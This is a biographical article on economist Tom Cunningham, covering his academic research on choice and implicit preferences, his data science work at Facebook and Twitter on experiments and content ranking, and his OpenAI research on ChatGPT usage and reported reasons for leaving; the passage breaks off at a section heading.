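# Tom Cunningham: an economist's career from academia to Meta, OpenAI and METR

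## Who is Tom Cunningham, and what did he study as an academic?

Tom Cunningham is an economist who studies how capable AI systems are and how they affect the economy. He works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and assesses their risks. His METR profile lists evaluation methods among his subjects, along with recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI. Before METR, he spent about two years at OpenAI, where he co-wrote *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). His departure in September 2025 drew press attention. Before OpenAI, he was a data scientist at Facebook and Twitter, and before that an academic who worked mostly on why people make inconsistent choices.

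The dates below come from Cunningham's 2025 CV.

| Years | Place | Role or degree |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–1998 | University of Otago, New Zealand | BA (Honours), philosophy |
| 1999–2003 | Equillia | Programmer and manager |
| 2003–2005 | LOVEFiLM | Programmer, manager and analyst |
| 2004–2005 | Birkbeck, London | Postgraduate certificate, economics |
| 2005–2006 | London School of Economics (LSE) | MSc, economics and philosophy |
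| 2006–2012 | LSE | MRes and PhD, economics |
| 2006–2007 | Europe Economics | Analyst |
| 2007 | Zoopla | Consultant |
| 2009–2011 | Harvard | Visiting fellow |
| 2011–2012 | Harvard | College Fellow (postdoctoral) |
| 2012–2013 | Tel Aviv University | Postdoctoral researcher |
| 2013–2015 | Institute for International Economic Studies (IIES), Stockholm | Assistant professor |
| 2014–2015 | Caltech | Visiting associate |
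| 2015–2020 | Facebook (now Meta) | Research scientist |
| 2021–2022 | Twitter | Senior staff data scientist |
| 2023 | Integrity Institute | Resident fellow |
| 2023–2024 | OpenAI | Data science |
| 2024–2025 | OpenAI | Economic research |
| 2025– | METR | Technical staff |

Cunningham came to economics late. After his philosophy degree he worked in software for about six years, first on programs for managing customer relations and then at the film-rental company LOVEFiLM. He took the Birkbeck certificate while still working at LOVEFiLM. Early in the doctorate he also worked as an analyst at a consultancy and helped the property website Zoopla predict house prices. His website lists comment pieces for the *Guardian* from 2008 and 2009, and a 2010 election briefing on public finance that he wrote with Ethan Ilzetzki for the LSE.

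Cunningham spent the second half of his PhD at Harvard and stayed there for his first postdoctoral year. His only assistant professorship was in Stockholm, and his year at Caltech overlapped with it. A draft paper from August 2015 still lists his Stockholm address, and his CV lists him at Facebook from the same year.

### Leaders and voters

His first publications were about politics, written with the LSE economist Francesco Caselli. *Leader Behaviour and the Natural Resource Curse* (2009) uses rulers' incentives to examine the old puzzle of why a country's total output can fall when its income from oil or minerals rises. More resource money can lead a ruler to invest in infrastructure and the rule of law, or to neglect both, depending on how the money changes the ruler's chance of keeping power. The effect of resources on growth can therefore change direction as resources become more abundant.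 The paper is his most cited academic work by a clear margin, with 127 citations for the journal version in EconPapers' *Details about Thomas E. Cunningham*.

Inés Moreno de Barreda and Massimo Morelli joined as co-authors on the second paper, *The Incumbency Effects of Signalling* (2013). In its model, voters know more about the incumbent than about the challenger, but the information is noisy and the incumbent can work to make it more favourable. Incumbents then win more often than challengers of the same average quality, even though voters are fully rational. The paper proposes requiring more than 50% of the vote for re-election, mainly because a higher threshold discourages weak politicians from trying to look better than they are.

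### Comparisons

Most of his academic work was about how individuals make decisions. In a blog post, he gave the example that a $5 discount feels more valuable on a $20 radio than on a $500 bed (Cunningham 2016). He collected cases like this throughout his doctorate, and in *Comparisons and Choice* (Cunningham 2011) he proposed one rule to cover them: seeing larger values along some dimension, such as price or quantity, makes a person less sensitive to differences along that dimension.

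The formal version uses the marginal rate of substitution, which is how much of one thing a person would give up for a little more of another. If any option the person has recently seen increases along one dimension, they will give up less of anything else, or the same amount, for a little more of that dimension. Several known oddities follow from this. Someone who has just considered a high price cares less about each dollar and will pay more for the next item, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Someone who has just considered a large quantity will pay less for the next quantity they are offered. Stocking an expensive product can also increase sales of the product next to it, even if nobody buys the expensive one.

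The second part of the theory matters more for what came later. Two choices a person makes at the same moment share the same history, so they should be consistent. Inconsistencies between separate groups of subjects should therefore disappear when one person answers both questions together. Cunningham thought the evidence pointed this way but admitted that very few studies had tested it directly.

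He then applied the rule to retail prices. If shoppers care less about a dollar when prices are high, sellers can add larger markups to costlier goods, and the prices of those goods will also vary more from shop to shop. Retailers rarely reveal their costs, so he collected the costs and prices of 3,500 goods from a chain drugstore by hand, and found that markups tracked costs very closely. This fits the theory, but the data are a snapshot of one chain and can't by themselves rule out other reasons why expensive goods carry larger markups.

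By 2016 he no longer believed in the rule, at least as a law. His post lists half a dozen rival laws of comparison, including his own, and argues that none is hardwired. He thought each paper, his own included, seemed to unify the evidence only because it covered the evidence selectively. Each law works where it happens to match a sensible inference. His own rule holds, for example, when a traveller sees a 10,000-kronor banknote and reasonably concludes that one krona isn't worth much. But if a stall that sells one, two or three apples at a dollar each switches to packs of two, three or four at the same unit price, Cunningham's intuition is that buyers of two will tend to move to three, because the packs on offer are a clue to what other people want. His rule makes no clear prediction here, because prices and quantities have both gone up.

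Many of these effects persist even when people know that the options carry no information, so Cunningham did not conclude that people are simply being rational. The inference seems to happen without access to what people consciously know, and he already had a model of this kind of inference.

### Knowledge that the chooser cannot inspect

Psychologists often explain biased judgement with two mental systems: a quick automatic one ("System 1") that uses only part of the evidence, and a slow reflective one ("System 2") that uses all of it but takes effort. Cunningham (2013), in *Biases and Implicit Knowledge*, pointed to two facts that this account explains poorly. Many biases persist when the stakes are high, even though high stakes should engage the reflective system and remove them. Biases also often shrink or vanish when people judge two cases side by side, which the account does not predict.

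His solution was to assume that the automatic system has information the reflective system lacks. He compares this to going to a baseball card auction with your sister. You can spot forgeries and she can't, but you rely on her to remember what every card is worth. She gives you one figure for a whole packet, and you can't work out how much of it comes from the card you know to be fake. So you bid different amounts for two packets that are identical except that one contains a forged Babe Ruth and the other a forged Ty Cobb, even though both forgeries are worthless. When you see the packets side by side, you can tell that her figures differ only because of the values she gives the fakes, so you bid the same for both.

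In symbols, *v* is the unknown value, *x* is what both systems see, *z* is what only the reflective system knows (which cards are fake), and *α* is what only the automatic system knows (card prices). The three relevant estimates are:

- automatic: E1 = E(v | x, α)
- reflective: E2 = E(v | x, z, E1)
- pooled: EP = E(v | x, z, α)

The bias of careful thought is E2 − EP, the loss from hearing only the sister's total. It arises only if the two private pieces of information interact. If each added its own amount to the value, the reflective system could make its correction and lose nothing. A rewritten version, *Hierarchical Aggregation of Information and Decision-Making* (Cunningham 2015), gives an extreme case in which the best estimate is the product of the two pieces and the reflective system's piece averages zero. The automatic system's estimate is then always zero, so it conveys none of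 that system's private information.

The rewrite also explains how to distinguish this model from its competitors. If people were just inattentive, they would often pick an option that is plainly worse than another available one, and they rarely do. If their preferences varied at random, features they know to be irrelevant would not bias their choices in a consistent direction. Cunningham's model predicts that these features bias people consistently across separate decisions, but that people choose sensibly within each decision. For example, a buyer might value a toy differently at $10 than at $7 plus $3 shipping when the offers appear separately, but be indifferent when both are on the same page.

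Cunningham argues that framing effects arise because people have trouble combining what they know, whereas some economists take them as a sign that people have no true preferences. If he is right, a researcher could recover people's true preferences by showing them pairs of options that differ only in the irrelevant feature.

### Implicit preferences

A small pattern of choices between coloured shapes in the 2015 draft became the basis of a longer project with Jonathan de Quidt, an economist at the Stockholm institute. A first version came out as *Implicit Preferences Inferred from Choice* (Cunningham and de Quidt, 2016). *Implicit Preferences* (Cunningham and de Quidt, 2022) is the fullest statement of the work, and its main example is a hiring manager.

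The manager chooses between two applicants at a time. Each applicant is a man or a woman and has either an MBA or a PhD. When the degrees match, the manager picks the woman. When they differ, the manager picks the man. That gives four choices:

1. the woman with an MBA over the man with an MBA
2. the man with an MBA over the woman with a PhD
3. the woman with a PhD over the man with a PhD
4. the man with a PhD over the woman with an MBA

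The list begins and ends with the same applicant. If a manager gave each applicant a fixed score and chose the one with the higher score, the woman with the MBA would have to outscore herself. Gender must therefore count differently in different comparisons.

Cunningham and de Quidt split an applicant's appeal into a fixed explicit value and an implicit part whose influence depends on the comparison. In a made-up example, the manager openly gives a woman 1 point and a man 0, and ignores degrees. An implicit preference then adds something to every man's score and subtracts the same amount from every woman's. That amount is 0.2 when the applicants differ only in gender, and 1 when their degrees differ too. The woman therefore wins by 0.8 to 0.2 when the degrees match, and the man wins by 1 to 0 when they differ, which fits all four of the manager's choices.

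Inferring the direction of the hidden preference from these numbers requires an assumption called dilution, which is that an implicit preference has more influence when its attribute is mixed with other differences. Without this assumption, the same four choices could come from a manager who openly favours men but has an implicit preference for women that is strongest when only gender differs. Dilution is plausible, since a biased choice is easier to disguise when the applicants differ in several ways, but the four choices don't prove it.

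An "implicit" preference may also be a conscious one. The authors give three explanations for the same pattern. The manager may prefer men but obey a rule against passing over an equally qualified woman. The manager may prefer men but want to look fair. Or the manager may sincerely think gender irrelevant but have a good feeling about male candidates that is hard to trace to its source. In the first two cases, the manager could be fully aware of the preference.

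Cunningham's own interest was in the third. In *On Unconscious Influences (Part 1)*, a guide for lay readers, Cunningham (2017) compares the conscious mind to a blind man and the unconscious to his guide dog. If the man is told that the crossing lights are broken, he will still follow the dog because it also sees the traffic, so the broken lights still affect when he crosses. Cunningham also explains that he looked for evidence in choices because reaction times and sweating palms may have little to do with what people decide, and people who misdescribe their reasons may just be inarticulate. He thought much of the existing evidence of both kinds was weak.

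In the 2022 paper, the pair reanalysed two published datasets and found signs of implicit selfishness and implicit attitudes to risk in one, and of implicit racial discrimination in the other. They had also run their own experiment, in which subjects proposed prison sentences for two defendants shown side by side. When one defendant was black and the other white, they got about the same sentence. When both were of the same race, black defendants got sentences about a year longer than white defendants did.

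The paper's publication status is unclear, and none of the sources cited here gives the *American Economic Review*'s decision. Cunningham's 2023 CV lists it as "revise and resubmit" at the journal, which means the editors had asked for changes before deciding. His 2025 CV lists it as a working paper and doesn't mention the journal, and his website still had it under working papers in early 2026. EconPapers' *Details about Jonathan de Quidt* shows no journal version either, though de Quidt last updated that profile in March 2023.

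### Leaving academia

Cunningham doesn't explain his move to Facebook in his CVs or in his posts about this research. The closest he comes is a digression about his PhD years in the 2016 post, which he published after the move. He remembers Friday nights at the National Bureau of Economic Research with a tuna sandwich and Reddit, and wondering whether he had stumbled into a field that people snigger about. If one point about relative thinking takes five years, he asks, "how long is it going to take to tidy up the whole house?" The passage reads as unhappy, but he took three more academic positions after his doctorate, and he says in his 2025 CV that he still does some academic work on cognition and decision-making.

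## What did he work on at Facebook, Twitter and the Integrity Institute?

Large online platforms employ economists to work out things like what an advertising slot is worth, whether one app takes users from another, and how a change to the feed affects what people do. Cunningham did this at Facebook from 2015 to 2020 and at Twitter from 2021 to 2022. In his 2023 CV, Cunningham calls himself one of the most senior data scientists at both companies and lists five subjects:

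- experiments: how to design them and how to read the results
- network effects: how an app's value to one person depends on who else uses it
- advertisers: how they respond to changes in ad auctions, targeting data or the number of ads
- strategy and antitrust: for example, whether a company's apps compete with one another
- content moderation: policy, ranking and the software that detects harmful posts

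His CVs are the only source for his advertising work and nearly everything he did at Twitter, but his Facebook work on strategy, experiments and content moderation produced documents that others can check.

One of these is a memo from 2018. It was written for Mark Zuckerberg and other executives and was mainly about competition from the company's own apps, according to PYMNTS's *Internal Memo Shows Facebook Worried More About Instagram, WhatsApp Growth*. Bloomberg Law's *Facebook Internal Memo on Rivals Undercuts Antitrust Defense* calls it "the Cunningham memo". The memo used internal data to show that where WhatsApp was popular, people hardly used Facebook's Messenger, and vice versa. Rival social apps succeeded only if they connected a different group of people, as LinkedIn does with colleagues. The memo left open whether Facebook and Instagram could coexist. A former employee quoted by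 SFist (2022) said the fear was that Instagram would reach "a tipping point". Congressional investigators later used the analysis against the company, and the House report on competition in digital markets cites it repeatedly to explain Facebook's dominance.

### Experiment splitting

Facebook tests changes to its feed with randomised experiments, which give a change to a random group of users and compare them with the rest. The company can then launch the changes that did best, but their measured effects tend to be exaggerated, a problem statisticians call the winner's curse. Each measured effect is the true effect plus some random error, and the changes that score highest are usually both good and lucky. If Facebook ran the winning tests again, most would show smaller effects.

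The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls every estimate towards the average. In the simplest case, the true effects average zero and both the effects and the errors follow a bell curve. The best guess is then the measured effect multiplied by:

α = variance of true effects / (variance of true effects + variance of errors)

If the two variances are equal, the analyst should halve every estimate. The difficulty is that nobody observes the true effects, and they may not follow a bell curve. Coey and Cunningham (2019), in *Improving Treatment Effect Estimators Through Experiment Splitting*, found a way to estimate the right amount of shrinkage without assuming that they do. Dominic Coey was a colleague at Facebook. The method has four steps:

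1. Randomly split the people in each experiment into two parts, each with its own treated and untreated users.
2. Measure the effect separately in each part.
3. Across all the experiments, find the formula that best predicts the second result from the first.
4. Use that formula's prediction as the estimate of each true effect.

Here is a made-up example with four experiments:

| Experiment | First part | Second part | Shrunk estimate |
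|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4% | +1.5% | +1% |
| B | +2% | 0% | +0.5% |
| C | −2% | −1% | −0.5% |
| D | −4% | −0.5% | −1% |

The straight line that best predicts the second column from the first has a slope of 0.25, so the +4% for experiment A becomes +1%. This works because the two parts contain different people, so the true effect carries over from the first part to the second but luck doesn't. Four experiments would be far too few in practice, since the slope would be mostly noise.

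The prediction can also use other measurements from the first part. If people in one experiment post much more but don't like, comment or click more than usual, the jump in posts is probably luck.

Coey and Cunningham tried this on 226 tests of Facebook's News Feed from 2018, each with at least 10 million people. They estimated the change in posts per person, with 23 other metrics available to help, and held out half of each experiment's data to score the methods. Their best version, which used all the metrics and averaged over ten random splits, reduced squared error by 44% compared with the raw estimates. James–Stein, a standard shrinkage formula, reduced it by 32%. With the same division of the data, a linear version of splitting that used only posts reduced it by 28%. Most of the advantage came from the other metrics, which splitting makes easy to include.

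Better estimates also improved the choice of which changes to launch. Launching every change with a positive raw estimate would have given a combined gain in posts of 11.2%, compared with 15.7% using the paper's best estimation method. However, the 226 tests were a convenience sample, and the analysis used only one day of data from each.

Later researchers have built on the idea. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) uses splitting to judge rules for deciding what to launch, because a rule that fits chance patterns can look good on past experiments and then fail on new ones. In *Evaluating A/B Testing Methodologies via Sample Splitting*, Kessler, McQueen and Rokkanen (2025) point out that scores from split data are generally biased estimates of how a method would do on the full data, although they correctly estimate how it does on a split.

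Cunningham also wrote a working paper with Josh Kim, *Interpreting Experiments with Multiple Outcomes* (2020), about which metric a company should try to raise. According to his CVs, it covers composite metrics, which combine several outcomes into one score, and surrogacy, which means using a quick measure, such as clicks, in place of a slow one, such as whether people still use the site a year later.

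### The January 6 document

Cunningham says in both CVs that the report of the congressional investigation into the January 6 riot quotes him extensively. (Both give the year as 2020, but the riot was in 2021.) The link leads to *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* (2023), a draft by the staff of the House committee that investigated the riot. The committee didn't publish it, but KVIA reports that several news organisations obtained it. The committee's final report is a separate document of about 800 pages and, according to Fresh Air, includes very little of the staff's evidence on social media.

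The claim holds up for the draft. Cunningham appears on about half a dozen pages of the Facebook chapter. The staff interviewed him, and they quote a long passage from the farewell note he wrote to colleagues in December 2020.

He told them that the turning point was Zuckerberg's speech on free expression at Georgetown University in October 2019. (The draft's main text gives the year as 2018, but a footnote has the right date.) Facebook had already developed objective measures of news quality, such as how often other websites link to a news site. Demoting posts on that basis affected the political right more than the left. After the speech, Cunningham said, employees were told to avoid words like "trust" and "quality", and Zuckerberg wanted the company to rely on what users themselves valued.

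Cunningham named several measures that the company rejected or reversed. One demoted posts that had passed through a long chain of shares. Another, "sparing sharing", demoted posts by people who often shared misinformation. He called it "duct tape" but thought it was a reasonably good signal.

In the farewell note, Cunningham wrote that he was leaving despite challenging work and great pay. He believed Facebook was having a "net negative influence on politics in Western countries" and that its leaders weren't making a good-faith effort to fix this. He had seen a dozen proposals for measuring objective quality "diluted or killed". Some would have harmed conservative content more, and others couldn't be presented as what users wanted. Staff therefore had to justify demoting content by claiming that users disliked it, when their real aim was to demote low-quality content. He thought this made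 everything needlessly complicated. He also objected that the public policy team, which dealt with politicians, had a say in content decisions.

This account comes from someone who had decided to leave, but others at Facebook made similar criticisms. Dmitry Borodaenko, another former Facebook data scientist, told the staff much the same about objective quality. An employee who left in September 2020 also complained about the loss of sparing sharing. At least two senior people in Facebook's election-safety work had argued for separating content policy from public policy.

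Facebook responded, in a briefing to the committee's staff, that the emergency demotions it used around the 2020 election carried a high risk of hitting harmless posts and groups. The risk was real, since one employee estimated that if Facebook's software were to catch even 10% of hate speech, more than three quarters of the posts it flagged would not be hate speech. The estimate supports Facebook's caution about automatic removal, but the same employee used it to argue for more demotion, which does less damage than removal when the software is wrong.

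### Ranking by engagement

Cunningham resigned from Twitter in November 2022, according to the Integrity Institute's *Resident Fellow* profile, and began writing publicly about content moderation. He was a founding fellow of the institute, which brings together people who have worked on the safety of online platforms, and became a resident fellow in June 2023.

His first project after Twitter was a public spreadsheet of about 200 suspensions of prominent people on 12 platforms, from 2011 to early 2023. Cunningham (2023) explains that outsiders can rarely see how a platform moderates content, but the suspension of a famous user is public. But famous users are a small and unusual group, and platforms may treat them differently from other users.

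Cunningham's more ambitious piece, *Ranking by Engagement* (April 2023), makes six observations about engagement ranking, which orders a user's feed by how likely they are to click, like, comment on or share each post. Experiments consistently show that it increases retention, so more people keep coming back. Company leaders care most about this, and he thought they would usually give up a lot of engagement for a little more retention.

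The two can pull apart, depending on the content:

| Content | Effect on engagement | Effect on retention |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality: clickbait, spam, scams | Raises it | Lowers it |
| Sensitive: nudity, hate speech, partisan posts | Often raises it | Typically raises it |

A platform has a commercial reason to demote clickbait, even if clicks fall at first. Demoting sensitive content is harder to justify, because it keeps people on the site and many say they like it. Platforms still want less of it, since it upsets advertisers, regulators and their own staff, but they don't want people to see them removing it. So they look for another signal that catches the same posts, and justify the demotion by user preference or retention. He had complained about this practice in his farewell note, though here he treats it as a predictable response to outside pressure.

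An appendix puts the argument in terms of covariance, a measure of whether two properties tend to rise and fall together across posts. If engaging posts tend to be low in quality, a platform that gives quality more weight gets less engagement. The best available combinations of quality and engagement form a curve called the Pareto frontier, along which more of one means less of the other.

### What the platforms knew

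Much of the evidence for these claims was inside the companies. Cunningham helped to organise a one-day workshop to make some of it public. The 18 participants included staff from seven major platforms. The organisers drafted 20 propositions beforehand, and the group spent eight hours revising them and looking for agreement. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) set out the results alongside whatever public evidence they could find, some of it from leaked Facebook documents. *Ranking by Engagement and Non-Engagement Signals* (2025) appears to be the journal version, with the same ten authors and one more.

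The evidence that engagement ranking keeps people on a site is strong. In experiments in 2020, people who got a roughly chronological feed spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. But the normal feeds in such experiments also use many other signals, so engagement ranking may not explain the whole difference.

The effect of ranking by quality depends most on when it is measured. Facebook once removed some of its quality signals for a random group of users, and the largest effects came from removing those that targeted clickbait and pages stuffed with ads. After a month, the group was seeing about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years it was less active. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time fell by 0.5% in three weeks, then recovered within three months and continued to increase. Platforms typically run an experiment for only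 one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch a change, which in both cases would have been too short to show the long-run effect correctly.

Some results seem to contradict the claim that engaging content is lower quality. For example, switching Facebook users to a chronological feed increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70%. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that the engagement-ranked feed also used quality signals, so comparing the two feeds can't show how engagement and quality are related.

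The authors thought the most promising next steps were better measures of quality and more surveys asking users about individual posts, such as whether a post was worth their time. Five of the seven platforms already used such surveys. A 15-day Facebook test in 2020 used predicted survey answers to rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. The evidence that using surveys increases retention is weaker than the abstract suggests. Several platforms reported a link at the workshop, but the authors knew of no clear public evidence for it.

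Changes in ranking typically had little effect on well-being or political polarisation, moving measures of them by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. The paper warns that this doesn't show platforms have no effect on society, because experiments on individual users miss effects such as publishers changing what they write to suit the ranking.

Cunningham tried to estimate the larger effect in another 2023 post by extrapolating from a study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election to the previous 20 years. He concluded that social media had probably not contributed hugely to polarisation in the United States. In his farewell note, he had cited research showing that Facebook increased polarisation on balance. The two claims are compatible, but he sounded much less alarmed in the later post.

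AI was a small part of his work at this point. The workshop included an hour for topics its participants chose, including generative AI. Some participants thought it could label content more cheaply, or let people describe the feed they wanted in their own words. The only work on AI in his 2023 CV is a post from that June about its effect on communication. He joined OpenAI before the end of the year.

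## What did he do at OpenAI, and why did he leave?

Cunningham joined OpenAI as a data scientist and moved in 2024 to its economic research team, which studies how people use AI and how it affects the economy.

Little about the first job is public. In his 2025 CV, Cunningham says he worked extensively on experiments with large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and on how the models behave. He also describes himself as one of the company's most senior data scientists. A Stanford profile from his time at OpenAI mentions model behaviour too, but neither document names any products he worked on or results he produced.

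He says he began working on the economics of AI in mid-2024. He describes the work, which covered both the short run and the long run, as writing assessments, analysing data, doing new research and dealing with academic economists. His job title may not have changed at the same time. The page for an April 2025 event, OpenAI's *Thinking Machines & AI Economics* (2025), lists him under economic research, but his biography there still calls him a data scientist.

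The team got a new boss soon after Cunningham started this work. It had until recently been part of AGI Readiness, a group that worked on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for much more capable AI. Miles Brundage, who led the group, left the company in October 2024. He announced in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that the economists would move under Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, OpenAI's first chief economist. Chatterji is a Duke University professor who had worked on economic policy in the Biden White House.

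Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer and a former Clinton aide, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, citing WIRED. The economists therefore worked under the executive in charge of OpenAI's public policy and lobbying. That July, OpenAI (2025) published an economic analysis under the heading "Global Affairs" that began with the time ChatGPT had saved teachers and state employees.

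### How People Use ChatGPT

Cunningham's main publication from OpenAI is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a working paper with Chatterji, the Harvard economist David Deming and four others. The paper uses the company's own records, whereas earlier research had mostly relied on surveys, in which people may misreport what they do. The authors are listed alphabetically, so we can't infer Cunningham's share of the work from his position.

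The main sample is a random selection of messages that people sent between May 2024 and June 2025 on the consumer plans (Free, Plus and Pro), so it leaves out accounts that companies buy for their staff. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, gives the size as 1.5 million conversations.

None of the researchers read the messages. They wrote prompts that defined sets of categories, and an LLM then assigned each message to a category. Deming says the model was GPT-5. The main questions were:

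- Was the message for paid work?
- What was the conversation about?
- Was the user asking (looking for information or advice), doing (getting the chatbot to produce something) or expressing (neither)?
- Which work activity did it match in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what each occupation involves?

For example, a request to rewrite an email to a client would probably count as work, writing and doing. If the same person asks whether to repair or replace a boiler at home, that would count as non-work, practical guidance and asking. The method protects privacy, but the results depend on the model labelling messages correctly. The authors printed most of the prompts in one appendix and explained in another how they checked them.

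They also wanted to know how use differed by occupation and education. To find out, they used a "data clean room", a secure system that lets researchers link two sets of records but see only group totals. Each group had to include at least 100 users, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

The paper's best-known finding is that most use has nothing to do with work:

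| Measure | Earlier | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of messages not for work | 53% (a year before) | More than 70% |
| Share of users with typically feminine names | 37% (January 2024) | 52% |
| Weekly users | – | 700 million, about 10% of the world's adults |
| Messages per week | – | 18 billion |

Work messages also increased over this period, but non-work messages increased faster. Chatterji and colleagues point out that most economists writing about AI have looked at paid work, and argue that AI's effect on what people do outside work is about as large and may be larger.

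OpenAI doesn't ask for gender, so the gender figures cover only users whose first names are typically masculine or feminine. About 80% of the earliest users had masculine names. By May 2025, adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones.

Three topics made up nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations: practical guidance (28.3%), writing (28.1%) and seeking information (21.3%), according to DeepLearning.AI's summary, *What ChatGPT Users Want*. Programming was a small part of the total. About one message in ten involved tutoring.

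Overall, 49% of messages were asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing. Doing made up 56% of work-related messages, and writing was the most common task at work. Educated people in well-paid professional jobs were more likely than others to use ChatGPT for work. "How People Use ChatGPT" concludes that much of the chatbot's economic value comes from "decision support", meaning that it helps people think through choices as well as producing text.

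### What the messages can't show about jobs

This conclusion is about how people use ChatGPT, not about employment. In a report on an October 2025 event, Chatterji said the paper would tell officials "something about how AI is being used today by consumers". The report's headline went further: *OpenAI researchers see current chatbot use supporting — not replacing — workers* (Nextgov/FCW, 2025).

The data can't show whether AI is replacing workers. A message shows what someone asked for, but not whether the answer saved time, whether the employer later hired fewer people, or what would have happened without ChatGPT. The sample also includes only consumer messages, so it misses some of the most relevant cases, such as a company replacing its call centre workers with software built on an OpenAI model. One would expect work messages to increase if AI were helping workers, but also if it were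 helping some of them do the jobs of others.

*How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026), which the same OpenAI team published after Cunningham left, has this problem too. It covers more than 800,000 messages from US users. The team excluded tasks common to many jobs, such as summarising and scheduling. Of the remaining work messages, 43.5% were about tasks from an occupation other than the user's own. The share was 77% for customer experience workers and 75% for designers.

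OpenAI presents this as people expanding what they can do. One example is a marketer who fixes a website without waiting for a developer. That's good for the marketer, but the company may now need fewer developers, and we can't tell from the messages whether it does. OpenAI describes usage data as a possible early signal of changes that will appear later in ordinary labour statistics, which seems about right.

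### Newer figures

The figures in the 2025 paper are more than a year old. By August 2026, more than a billion people were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Making and analysing images and other media had become the fastest-growing use and made up 7.8% of messages. People were more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside it, where "asking" was still the largest category. The share of messages sent by people over 35 had grown in almost every country.

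The team now updates its figures regularly in a series called Signals. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, covers messages up to September 2026. It still leaves out enterprise accounts and the coding tool Codex, so OpenAI says it probably underrepresents business and technical use. The suggested citation lists Cunningham as an author, over a year after he left.

The new shares aren't directly comparable with the old ones because the sampling has changed. The 2025 paper picked conversations at random and then took one message from each. Signals picks messages at random, according to OpenAI's notes on method, so long conversations count for more. If one conversation has a single message about cooking and another has nine about a spreadsheet, cooking would make up half of the expected sample under the old method and a tenth under the new one. Some of the difference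 between the two series could therefore come from the method rather than from changes in how people used ChatGPT.

### The departure

Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025, the month the paper came out. In autumn 2025 he wrote publicly that he would explain "why I left OpenAI another time", but he doesn't appear to have done so. His METR profile mentions his OpenAI team and the ChatGPT paper, but neither the profile nor his 2025 CV gives a reason for the move.

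What is known about Cunningham's reasons for leaving comes from a December 2025 WIRED report, which other outlets retold. The fullest of these accounts, eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), says he had become frustrated with limits on publishing certain kinds of work. In an internal farewell message, he reportedly described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of the team had also left in recent months.

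People who spoke to WIRED anonymously also said OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing research on the economic downsides of AI, such as job losses, and preferred positive findings, like a recent report that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* that an economist who had previously worked with OpenAI made a similar claim, also anonymously.

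eWeek, Gizmodo and Landymore all credit WIRED, so their articles amount to one source for Cunningham's reasons for leaving. None of them claims to have seen his farewell message, which doesn't seem to be public. Landymore says WIRED had four sources. They may well have been in a position to know, but readers can't judge how close they were to the decision or whether they had grievances of their own.

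The wording also became harsher as it spread. eWeek quotes only the words "de facto advocacy arm" from the message and says Cunningham described a tension between two roles. In Gizmodo's version, the team was "pretty much functioning" as an advocacy arm. Landymore wrote that the team was acting like a "propaganda arm", which is a paraphrase, not a quotation from Cunningham. Both eWeek's and Landymore's headlines go further still. A researcher can complain about being pulled towards advocacy without claiming that the company is hiding the truth.

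Landymore also describes OpenAI's presentation of the ChatGPT study as possibly "suspiciously glowing", without mentioning that Cunningham co-wrote the paper. The paper reports patterns of use, but in its announcement OpenAI says the widening adoption supports its belief that access to AI should be "a basic right". Counting messages can't establish that. The announcement is ordinary corporate publicity and doesn't show that anyone suppressed a finding, but it's a small public example of a company using its research for advocacy.

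The reported complaint also resembles one that Cunningham definitely made. In his 2020 farewell note at Facebook, he objected that the public policy team had a say in content decisions and that staff couldn't give their real reasons for demoting posts. The resemblance makes the WIRED account more believable, but it doesn't show what he wrote in 2025, and he may have had other reasons for going to METR.

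### OpenAI's answer

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded to the concerns in an internal Slack message after Cunningham left. WIRED saw this message itself, according to eWeek, so the sourcing is better here. Kwon argued that OpenAI is more than a research institution because it puts AI into the world, and so "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". He wrote that he wasn't saying the company should avoid talking about hard subjects. In Landymore's account, he wanted it to "build solutions" as well as publish research on them.

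There is a reasonable case for this, because a company that finds its product is harming people should do more than publish a paper and move on. But it can tell people about the problem promptly while it works on a solution. If research has to wait for a solution, the public may hear last about the problems that are hardest to solve. In the quoted parts of his message, Kwon doesn't say whether he wanted researchers to wait.

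OpenAI also denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji. He said the team helps OpenAI, policymakers and the public understand how AI is shaping the economy, including where "disruptions may arise". The later studies and regular data releases support his claim about expansion. But a team can publish more and still hold back its least flattering results, so his statement doesn't settle the dispute.

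### Brundage's earlier complaint

The WIRED report also mentioned Brundage, who had left a year earlier and explained why publicly, under his own name. He wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything that mattered to him.

eWeek and Landymore quote the complaint without the qualification that followed. Brundage thought it reasonable for a company to have some limits on publishing, and he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's own rules. For him, though, the constraints had "become too much". He gave other reasons too: he wanted to be less biased, and he felt he had already done much of what he set out to do at the company. He added that people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake.

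His post is good evidence that a senior researcher found the publishing limits a burden in 2024. It doesn't show that OpenAI blocked research for being unfavourable, and it doesn't cover how the economists fared under Chatterji.

### Later reports about the team

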